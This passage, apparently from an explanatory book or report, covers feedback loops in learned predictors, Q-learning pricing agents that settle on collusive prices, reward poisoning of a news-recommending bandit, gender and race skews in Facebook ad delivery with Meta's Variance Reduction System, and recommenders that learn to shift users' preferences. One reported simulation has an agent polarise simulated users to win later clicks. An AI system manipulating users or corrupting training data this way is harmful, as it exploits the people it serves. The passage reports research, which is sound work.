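where s is what the video earns on its own merits and β is the strength of the feedback. Let s be two minutes and β be 0.5. If the model starts by predicting 10 minutes, retraining brings the prediction to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and eventually to 4. If it starts at zero, it goes to 2, 3 and 3.5, and again approaches 4. Unlike the greedy learner, this loop forgets its starting point. With β at 1.1, though, the predictions run away: 10, 13, 16.3 and so on.

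Hardt proves that strong loops like this do not have to amplify whatever the model happens to do, although some researchers fear that they must. If the engineers add a large enough penalty on high predictions, retraining settles even under strong feedback, and the final predictions are proportional to s, so the videos rank by merit.

That reassuring result assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt also covers the case where its strength varies, in which the ranking can be wrong. Suppose video A has an s of 3 minutes and a β of 0.2, so its prediction settles at 3/(1 − 0.2) = 3.75 minutes. Video B has an s of 2 minutes but a β of 0.6, perhaps because people leave it running when it starts by itself, so its prediction settles at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 minutes. The platform ranks B above A even though A has the higher s. Both predictions are accurate, so testing their accuracy would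 not reveal the error.

An operator can sometimes work out from two rounds of retraining where a loop will settle. In the example that started at 10, the first retraining changed the prediction by −3 and the second by −1.5. The ratio of the changes gives β = 0.5, so s = 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2 and the final value is 4. But the calculation assumes that tastes and the strength of the feedback stay the same between rounds. On a real platform they probably change, and Hardt shows that the ratio then no longer isolates β.

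A model can be stable without having the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system that forecasts people's behaviour could similarly lower its error by making them more predictable, which is the concern that Krueger and colleagues raised about predicting clicks.

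### Rivals and people who adapt

Other learning systems may be adjusting at the same time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this with simulated sellers in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Each seller used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning, to keep a table estimating the long-term profit from each possible price in each situation. In the main version, two sellers set their prices at the same time in each round and remembered recent prices. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

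The sellers typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. With three or four sellers the effect was weaker but still substantial. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut, its rival cut prices too, and then both gradually raised them again. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish defectors, which many economists use to distinguish collusion from prices that happen to be high.

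Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the response to undercutting appeared again. They then froze the learned policies to test whether this response was a punishment that deterred undercutting. When they forced a seller to raise its price, which no cartel would want to punish, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. When they matched sellers from separate runs, the markup measure fell by 80 per cent. They also calculated each seller's best response to its partner and found that deviating would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. So the supposed punishment didn't make cheating unprofitable, but the sellers had never found the deviation that would have raised their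 profits.

The high prices replicated, but the accepted explanation for them did not hold up. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can lock in with positive probability and without communication. It warns that anyone policing such systems with tests that look for punishment can miss these prices.

How often this happens in real markets is less clear. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly set prices with Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the learning time in the original simulations at about a million steps, or 114 years at one price change an hour, although the article turns to newer algorithms to avoid this delay. However, *Learning to Charge More* cites field evidence that pricing software raised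 margins only in markets with more than one station, as one would expect if it had weakened competition between sellers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) notes that researchers have looked beyond Q-learning and explored algorithmic collusion with upper confidence bound rules and large language models.

A designer who tested one seller's software alone would see none of this, because the high price results from the two sellers' programs interacting. Calvano and colleagues note that when several Q-learners interact, theory gives no general guarantee that they will settle into stable behaviour, and researchers can check only afterwards whether they did. Advertising auctions present the same difficulty, because who sees an advert depends on what everyone else bids.

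People also adapt, some of them as part of their job. Gilbert and colleagues describe how a video recommender might lead creators to make more attention-grabbing material, including outrage and conspiracy theories. The recommender then chooses from a different pool of videos than the one its designers tested it on, so viewers see different videos even if its policy stays the same.

### Hostile feedback

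A bandit learns from its recorded rewards as if they were true. *Data poisoning* means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) found that small changes to recorded rewards could make a news recommender show a chosen article to chosen readers. The attack worked on both synthetic and real data, even when the article was the one the bandit rated worst for those readers.

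The attacker in this study had full knowledge of the algorithm and could alter its records, which is a strong assumption about an outsider. Even then, the attacker could not reach some readers, depending on what data the system already held. An attack can also change what readers other than the target see, which a defender could detect. Still, the result means that even a designer who perfectly understood the algorithm and its honest users could be wrong about what it will show, because she would also have to know who wants to interfere with it.

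### Predictable in kind, but not in detail?

A reasonable objection is that designers can predict the kinds of outcome these systems produce, and that any who claim to be surprised didn't look. Anyone who deploys a greedy learner can calculate the 18 per cent in advance. Goodhart's law is decades old, Hardt's equations give the end point of a feedback loop, and simulations repeatedly produce high prices. Gilbert and colleagues lean towards this view. They want designers to anticipate risks while specifying the system, and to record the reward, the reasons for it and the conditions for revisiting it in a public document that they call a Reward Report.

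A prediction of the general kind of behaviour can fit almost any outcome, which weakens the objection. "The optimiser will exploit some flaw in the reward" was true of the exercise app before launch, but it leaves out the injured runners and would have been equally true if the app had started waking people at night. The pricing research also shows that even the kind of behaviour can depend on details, since enough exploration makes the collusion disappear. The right remedy depends on details too. If high prices depend on a particular pair of sellers, separating them should bring prices down, at least until the sellers learn again. If each seller had its own punishment strategy, it would use that strategy against the next rival as well.

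The two views call for different work. Before launch, a designer who accepts the first can have the system explore enough to avoid lock-in, simulate the launch many times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary, test the system against other learners, and ask what besides fitness would lead users to tap. The second view gives her reason to expect that these steps will miss something, so she would start with few users, break the results down by group, and keep a way to undo what the system has learned.

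The evidence supports the first view about what types of failure can occur, and sometimes about how likely they are, but it supports the second about who will be affected, which is usually what an overseer most needs to know.

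## What have ad delivery systems done that advertisers did not ask for?

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and the platform then chooses which of those people see it. The platform's choice can greatly change the audience. In experiments published in 2019, researchers aimed ads for eleven kinds of job at the same people, at the same time and with the same budget. The ads for lumber work went mostly to white men, and the ads for supermarket cashiers went mostly to women. The researchers had not asked for these results, and probably nobody at Facebook had written a rule to produce them.

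### From an audience to an exposure

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides online advertising into two phases. During *ad creation*, the advertiser supplies text and images, describes an audience, and sets a budget and an objective such as views, clicks or sales. The audience might be all adults in the United States, or the people on a list of phone numbers that the advertiser uploads. During *ad delivery*, the platform spends the budget. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The platform generally bids for advertisers, within the spending limits they set.

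The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta, Facebook's owner, ranks the competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user who sees the ad will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on it. The quality score estimates how good the ad's content is. Meta's machine learning controls both of these and the bid, and the advertiser sees none of the three.

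An ad platform is therefore an optimiser much like the one in the exercise app. Its actions are ads and its reward is clicks or sales, but rival bids also affect what each user sees.

Suppose an advertiser bids 50 cents a click for a lumber-job ad, and the system predicts a 2 per cent chance that a certain man will click and a 1 per cent chance that a certain woman will. Leaving aside the quality score, the ad is worth 1 cent in the auction for the man and half a cent in the auction for the woman. If the best rival ad is worth 0.8 cents in both, only the man sees the lumber ad. The auction has turned a twofold difference in the prediction into an all-or-nothing difference in exposure. Across many users the split would be less stark, since predictions and rival ads vary from person to person.

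The same split can arise when the predictions are equal. Suppose an advertiser also bids 50 cents for a science course ad, and the system predicts a 1.5 per cent chance of a click for both the man and the woman. The ad is then worth 0.75 cents in both auctions. If shops compete hard to reach women, the best rival ad might be worth 0.6 cents for the man and 0.9 cents for the woman, so again only the man sees the science course ad.

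### When women's attention costs more

In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which Facebook consistently showed to more men than women. A lack of interest among women can't account for this, because Ali and colleagues recount that women clicked on these ads at a higher rate than men. Facebook also had more female users. Lambrecht and Tucker hypothesized that rival advertisers bid more to reach women because women click more, so an ad is more likely to lose the auctions for them.

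Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. They ran several copies at each budget and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 for an audience of all US users and −0.73 for an audience drawn from random phone numbers. These results fit the hypothesis well, although the team varied only its own budget and could not observe the rival bids.

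An employer with a small budget can thus end up with a mostly male audience even if the platform predicts that women would be just as interested. Because the employer asked for the ad to be shown to everyone, it would have no reason to suspect this.

### How a picture changes the audience

For their other experiments, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and varied the ad. They spent over $8,500 in all, on hundreds of ads. To test ads on equivalent audiences without making the ads compete with each other, they generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers each. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users, so the team could show different ads to different groups. They also repeated key experiments with all US users as the audience.

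They began with one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, both aimed at adults of any sex. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 per cent male on average, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90 per cent female. The team then reduced each ad to a web link with a blank image, and the audiences were 48 and 40 per cent male. When they put the parts back separately, text and headlines made little difference, but the images restored the large gap.

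A bandit could produce such a gap by showing each ad to everyone at first and learning from the clicks. But the gap was there from the beginning of each run, so Facebook's system seems to have predicted the response before it had clicks to learn from. When the team swapped the two images about six and a half hours into a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, although the click rates of men and women had not changed significantly.

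To check whether software was classifying the images, the team made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, which looked like white squares on screen but still held the original image data. The team ran five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five of stereotypical interest to women, each in a visible and a nearly invisible version, plus five blank squares. When the team targeted all US users, the audience was about 60 per cent men for the masculine pictures and about 45 per cent men for the feminine ones. The nearly invisible versions had the same results as the visible ones. Users can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook most likely classified the images automatically and used the result to choose who saw them.

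In the exercise app, an engineer chose the starting estimate for each new message. Facebook apparently based its starting estimates partly on the ad's picture, so a stereotype in the system's past data can affect a new ad from the first time it is shown. That effect may last if few women see the ad.

### Jobs, homes and the measurement of race

Facebook's reports to advertisers break down an ad's audience by the sex users give in their profiles, but not by race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which are public and include each voter's race. They uploaded a list of about 900,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and about 890,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Because Facebook reports where an ad's viewers are, the team could infer that a viewer in Raleigh was probably one of the white voters.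 About 10 per cent of the ads went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race the team could not infer.

They then advertised eleven jobs, from janitor to artificial intelligence developer, to this same audience. Each job had five versions of the ad, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. The users who saw the ads for lumber work were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85 per cent female, and those who saw the taxi driver ads were 75 per cent Black. For the janitor ads, over 65 per cent of users were women and over 75 per cent were Black.

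The content of the ads must have contributed to these differences in delivery. Competition from other advertisers can't explain them, because all the ads ran at the same time and had the same target audience and budget.

The racial figures for jobs are somewhat less reliable than those for sex. All the white voters on the list came from one set of areas and all the Black voters from another, so a regional difference in taste would look like a racial one. The team removed this problem in its housing experiment by running each ad twice, once with the areas swapped. The white share of the audience still ranged from an estimated 27 per cent for luxury rentals to 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy, while differences by sex were small.

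A plain ad that linked to Google also reached a mostly Black audience, in about the same proportion as the most skewed housing ads. An uneven audience alone therefore doesn't show that the platform favoured one group, since more of the Black voters on the list may have been active on Facebook. The evidence is the difference in audience between ads that should have reached the same people.

Ali and colleagues claim this only for their own ads, which they ran with clicks as the objective, and another employer's lumber ads might reach a different audience. They also don't treat every skew as wrong. A man who misses a cosmetics ad loses very little, but US law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of jobs, housing and credit, and people who never see a job ad don't know they have something to complain about. Imana and colleagues cite later audits of employment and education ads that found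 skews which may break those laws.

### Political ads and scams

The platform's predictions also affect what advertisers pay. Facebook told advertisers that an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver. Suppose an ad needs a total value of 0.8 cents to win a certain voter's attention, and the platform credits one candidate's ad with 0.4 cents for relevance and an opponent's with 0.1 cents. The first candidate has to pay the remaining 0.4 cents, while the opponent has to pay 0.7 cents.

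*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study which found that an ad delivery system may charge two politicians vastly different amounts to reach the same audience at the same time, depending on whether its algorithms class the politician's views as matching the audience's. Candidates then pay more to reach people who disagree with them than people who already agree, and voters see less of the campaigns they might disagree with.

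According to internal Meta documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system tries to match ads to interests. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the documents in November 2025, in an article that appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One document estimated that "higher risk" scam ads were shown 15 billion times a day on Meta's platforms.

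This can happen without anyone at Meta intending it. The system uses clicks as a proxy for interest, and someone who falls for a fake investment offer clicks on it just as a satisfied customer would click on a real one. The system then predicts that this person is more likely to click on the next such ad, which raises that ad's value in the auction. The effect is expected from the auction formula, but its size is unknown because Reuters gives no figure for how many more scams these users see.

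Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view". He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He doesn't address the point about personalisation in his quoted reply.

According to the documents, Meta bans advertisers only if its software is at least 95 per cent certain that they are committing fraud. As a remedy below that level, Meta makes suspected scammers pay more to win ad auctions, which it calls a "penalty bid". Stone said that testing after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

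A penalty of this kind might protect the most susceptible users least. Suppose a scam ad bids 50 cents a click and the best rival ad is worth 0.7 cents per showing. The system predicts a 1.6 per cent chance of a click from a typical user and 3 per cent from someone who has clicked on scams before, so the scam is worth 0.8 and 1.5 cents per showing and wins both auctions. A penalty that halves the bid reduces these values to 0.4 and 0.75 cents. The total number of scam reports would fall because typical users no longer see the ad, but the person who has clicked on scams before still would.

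According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

### Which remedy for which cause?

If rival bids cause a skew, changing the platform's predictions won't remove it. In Lambrecht and Tucker's case, it might have made matters worse. Women clicked more than men, so accurate predictions would have helped the ad in auctions for women, countering the price difference. To reduce the skew, an employer could run a separate campaign for women with its own budget, or the platform could bear the extra cost of reaching them. However, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers targeting job, housing and credit ads by sex. That rule prevents employers from excluding women, but also from setting money aside to reach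 them.

If the platform's predictions cause the skew, the platform can switch them off for some kinds of ad and show those ads to a random sample of the audience, one of the options Ali and colleagues list. Raising the budget is a poor remedy in this case. In the lumber example, the platform has to win about 100 exposures to get a click from a woman and about 50 to get one from a man, so a woman's click costs twice as much. A platform seeking clicks would first spend most of a larger budget on reaching more men.

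Deleting sex and race from the system's data would probably not be enough, because other facts can stand in for them. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that political advertisers deliberately used such substitutes before the 2022 US midterm elections. After Facebook removed the options to target by race and political affiliation, the advertisers spent millions of dollars on interests that correlated with them. The users with one such interest, the film *The Breakfast Club*, were mostly Black, apparently because Facebook had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. The interest worked as a proxy for race even though Facebook was probably wrong about what these people liked. A learned delivery system can pick up such correlations without anyone looking for them, which may be why a recent EU law on political ads restricts the use of sensitive data in delivery as well as in targeting.

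Platforms could also correct the result without changing the predictions or the market. Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could constrain delivery to meet a chosen standard of fairness, and Meta later built a system that does roughly this for housing ads.

### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also stopped using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to develop what became the *Variance Reduction System*, or VRS.

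VRS starts work once a housing ad is running. At intervals it compares two figures for each group of users. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the ad exposures, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received over the last 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of exposures to this particular ad. The system then calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

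Variance here means roughly the share of exposures that would have to move from one group to another for the two sets of ratios to match, which differs from its usual meaning in statistics. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 per cent, but 40 per cent of an ad's exposures go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent.

VRS reduces the variance by multiplying the advertiser's bid. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid based on the latest measurement of variance and a list of numbers that summarises the person about to see an ad. The model does not receive the person's own race or sex. Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, so the lumber example can show how it works. If the model raises the bid for the woman from 50 to 85 cents, the ad's value rises from 0.5 to 0.85 cents and beats the rival's 0.8. Raising the bid also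 works against high rival bids. In the science course example, a bid of 65 cents would give the ad a value of about 0.98 cents and beat the rival's 0.9.

VRS can therefore reduce a skew without anyone working out what caused it. But VRS is itself a learned system, added on top of the first, and Imana and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how it makes its choices. Advertisers receive no information about the changes it makes to their bids.

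Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their ZIP code. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white, 30 per cent are African American and 10 per cent belong to other groups. Suppose also that a certain ZIP code is home to one in 10,000 white Americans, four in 10,000 African Americans and one in 10,000 people from other groups. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the ZIP code gives relative weights of 60, 120 and 10. Someone with that surname and ZIP code therefore has an estimated 63 per cent chance (120/190) of being African American.

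Meta applies a threshold of 50 per cent to these estimates, so it would count this person as African American, although more than a third of people with the same name and ZIP code would not be African American. Such errors mix the groups and would tend to make a racial skew look smaller than it is. Meta does not store the estimates in its user database, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

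### Thresholds and results

The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 10 per cent or at most 5 per cent, so some ads can have a higher variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance every four months. The table gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Housing ads with | Variance at most | Sex: target | Sex: result | Race: target | Race: result |
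|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more exposures | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more exposures | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 exposures | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 exposures | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's first four reports found that it had also done so in the four earlier periods, the first of which began in January 2023. Meta presented the first report's finding as another step towards fairness in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

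However, the 10 per cent limit allows a small group to lose most of its share of an ad's exposures. Suppose the eligible ratios for an ad are 56 per cent white, 13 per cent African American, 19 per cent Hispanic and 12 per cent other. If white users get 66 per cent of the ad's exposures and African Americans get 3 per cent, with the other two groups unchanged, the variance is exactly 10 per cent. The ad meets the limit even though African Americans have lost more than three-quarters of their share. The ad would exceed the 5 per cent limit, but Meta can meet its target even if over a third of ads with 300 or more exposures exceed that limit for race.

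Guidehouse's review also had a narrow basis. It recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and matched Meta's figures in every row, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It did test parts of the process on artificial data it created. Meta estimates each eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, and Guidehouse found the sampling consistent with random selection. It also found that coverage was sensitive to the 50 per cent threshold for estimating race, but accepted the threshold as standard practice.

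Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer, Guidehouse, has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent.

### What compliance can leave out

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying pairs of identical real-world ads, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced variance, but the ads with VRS reached fewer people and cost advertisers more for each person reached.

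They also argue that the settlement's terms would let Meta comply without giving anyone better access to housing. One reason is that variance is calculated from exposures, not people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60 men and 40 women see an ad once each. The platform could reduce the variance to zero by not showing the ad to ten of those men and showing it twice to ten of the women. Ten fewer men would learn about the home, with no increase in the number of women. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down*, because it reduces a disparity by taking something away from the better-served group.

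Coverage also counts every ad equally, however many exposures it has. Suppose 92 ads have 2,000 exposures each and eight have a million each. If VRS corrects only the 92 small ads, 92 per cent of the ads comply, which is enough for every target in the table, but they account for only about 2 per cent of the exposures. Imana and colleagues show that the terms permit this, but not that Meta has done it.

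They think the extra cost is avoidable. They tried an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost advertisers less. It is also easier for an outsider to understand than a learned model that adjusts bids one auction at a time.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta would be subject to court oversight and regular review through 27 June 2026. The department's case page lists Guidehouse's five reports, but it was last updated in January 2025, so it does not show whether Meta has kept VRS running for housing ads since the June 2026 deadline. VRS changes the bids but does not remove the causes of the skew. If Meta turned it off, the same predictions and rival bids would again determine who sees a housing ad, and the audiences would probably drift back to what they were before.

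## Do recommenders learn to change people, or only to select for them?

A feed shows the same person dozens of items a day, often for years, so it may affect what that person later wants to see. People often confuse the claim that a recommender finds content people react to with the claim that it learns to change their preferences because doing so increases its reward.

Suppose a video app shows a cookery fan an angry political clip. She watches it, so the app shows her more, and after a month she is angrier. The app has found content she reacts to, and her anger is a side effect. An app that had learned to change her would show her the clips because angry people watch more videos, even if cookery videos would have brought a higher reward that day. It could learn this only if the clips changed her, the change later raised the reward, and the algorithm credited the early clips with that later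 reward.

### Switching a feed on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

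That could mean that feeds don't influence opinions, or that the algorithm had already influenced them and the effect lasted after it was switched off. To tell these apart, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid US users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

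Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

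Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Switching it on or off did not significantly change people's party identification or their hostility towards the other party (*affective polarisation*). Opinions on current issues may shift faster than party loyalties, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works.

The accounts that people followed help to explain why only switching the algorithm on made a difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. Among the people who switched it on, 11.7 per cent ended up following a conservative account, against 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so people who later switch the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts they followed while it was on. The experiment also can't fully rule out that people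 who had opted out of X's default feed are easier to sway than everyone else.

So a live feed can change people, and the change can last. But the experiment doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may have learned that they draw reactions, or someone at X may have set the ranking that way. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the platform. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on, but that could be entirely because the posts were more appealing, rather than because people's opinions had changed.

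### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content in the feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. The extension flagged posts that showed at least four of them.

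All participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had the flagged posts pushed far down their feeds, others had extra flagged posts added near the top, and randomly assigned control groups kept their normal feeds. At the end, everyone rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to at least three years of change in American society. Northeastern University gives about two points in each direction for the version published in 2025. It is a little odd that the effects are so similar, because one treatment cut exposure by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent. Both intervals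 nearly reach zero, so the true sizes could be quite different.

In surveys inside the feed, anger also fell or rose by about five points out of 100. Surveys after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these changes were probably short-lived.

An optimiser has an incentive to make users angrier only if angrier users engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes, which is weak evidence against an incentive to make people hostile. The repost rate was 1.07 per cent among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52 per cent in their control group, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Platforms care about much smaller gains, such as the 0.07 per cent rise in watch time that YouTube's team reported from exploration.

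A ranking algorithm could also spread hostility without favouring hostile posts over other political ones. The posts that the extension flagged as hostile drew no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts in general drew more than non-political ones. Before the intervention, about 32 per cent of the posts people saw were political, and the extension flagged a third of those. If an algorithm optimising for engagement raised the political share to 50 per cent, and a third of political posts were still hostile, flagged posts would rise from about 11 to about 17 per cent of the feed.

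### A simulation that polarises first

A *user tampering* strategy changes a user's preferences to raise later reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) built a small simulation to see whether reinforcement learning would produce one.

In each episode, the recommender shows one simulated user 30 political posts in a row. For each post it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it receives one point if the user clicks. Its state consists of six counts: how many posts from each source the user has seen, and how many of those the user clicked. The state does not include the user's opinions, which the simulation represents as three probabilities of clicking. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. A centrist starts at 40 per cent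 for centrist posts and 20 per cent for the rest. The program picks one of five such users at random for each episode.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also let the users change. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, though the chance can't rise above 75 per cent. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

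To see why this creates an incentive, suppose the factor is always 1.1. If a recommender shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows her seven right-wing posts first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but her chance of clicking left-wing posts reaches the ceiling. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18. A bandit would not select the right-wing posts to gain later clicks, because it selects posts for immediate clicks, and a right-wing post averages 0.1 while a left-wing post averages 0.4.

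The researchers trained a Q-learning agent, the kind used in the pricing studies, and counted later clicks almost as much as immediate ones. With left-wing users, the agent learned to show left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed which side the user was on. It then showed mostly right-wing posts for about another quarter and mostly left-wing posts for the rest. It did the same for right-wing users with left and right swapped, and gave centrists what they had liked from the start. It used the same three phases on simulated users that were not in its training.

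Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test for user tampering, which compares the real policy with the one the same training process would produce if posts had no effect on preferences. If the two policies make different recommendations in some situation, the real policy exploits user tampering. The agent's second phase fails the test because it shows right-wing posts to someone already known to be on the left, and there would be no reason to do that if posts couldn't change preferences. The cookery fan's app might pass, because it would show her political clips in either case as long as she watched them.

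The result depends on the rule that opposing posts polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on published research but call their version greatly simplified. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that showed people more content from the other side have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. If opposing posts made the simulated users more moderate, this strategy would lose clicks and the agent would have to learn a different one.

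A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then kept to whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because the agent converged on tampering each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy was nearly as good. But since the rewards were so close, a small drop in the reward for tampering might have changed the outcome. The simulated users always stay for all 30 posts, whereas real people might close the app after the third post that annoys them.

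In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) instead rewarded simulated recommenders directly for shifting users' beliefs. This is much more relevant to what a malicious operator could build than to what a system rewarded for clicks would learn by itself.

### Can a short-sighted algorithm do the same?

A contextual bandit cannot plan to manipulate people over time, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, but selection among many short-sighted learners can bring back the incentive to do so.

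Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the same round, but lowers the next round's score by one point. A learner that always defects averages −½ point per round, compared with zero for one that always cooperates. In the exercise app, defecting could be sending a pushy message that gets a tap today but makes the user less responsive tomorrow.

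A learner that gives no weight to future rewards should defect, and the ordinary short-sighted learners did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so their copies spread. Many populations ended up cooperating, although each learner still optimized only for the current round's reward. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent selection.

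This can happen even without an outer layer of selection. Krueger and colleagues ran an epsilon-greedy learner that ignored future rewards, and in three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it rarely changes its action, it mostly compares the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which is zero, with the reward for defecting after defecting, which is −½. In effect, this learner is a bandit whose context leaves out its own previous action. Adding that action to the context would remove the confusion, since defecting gives a higher reward in the current round whatever the previous action was.

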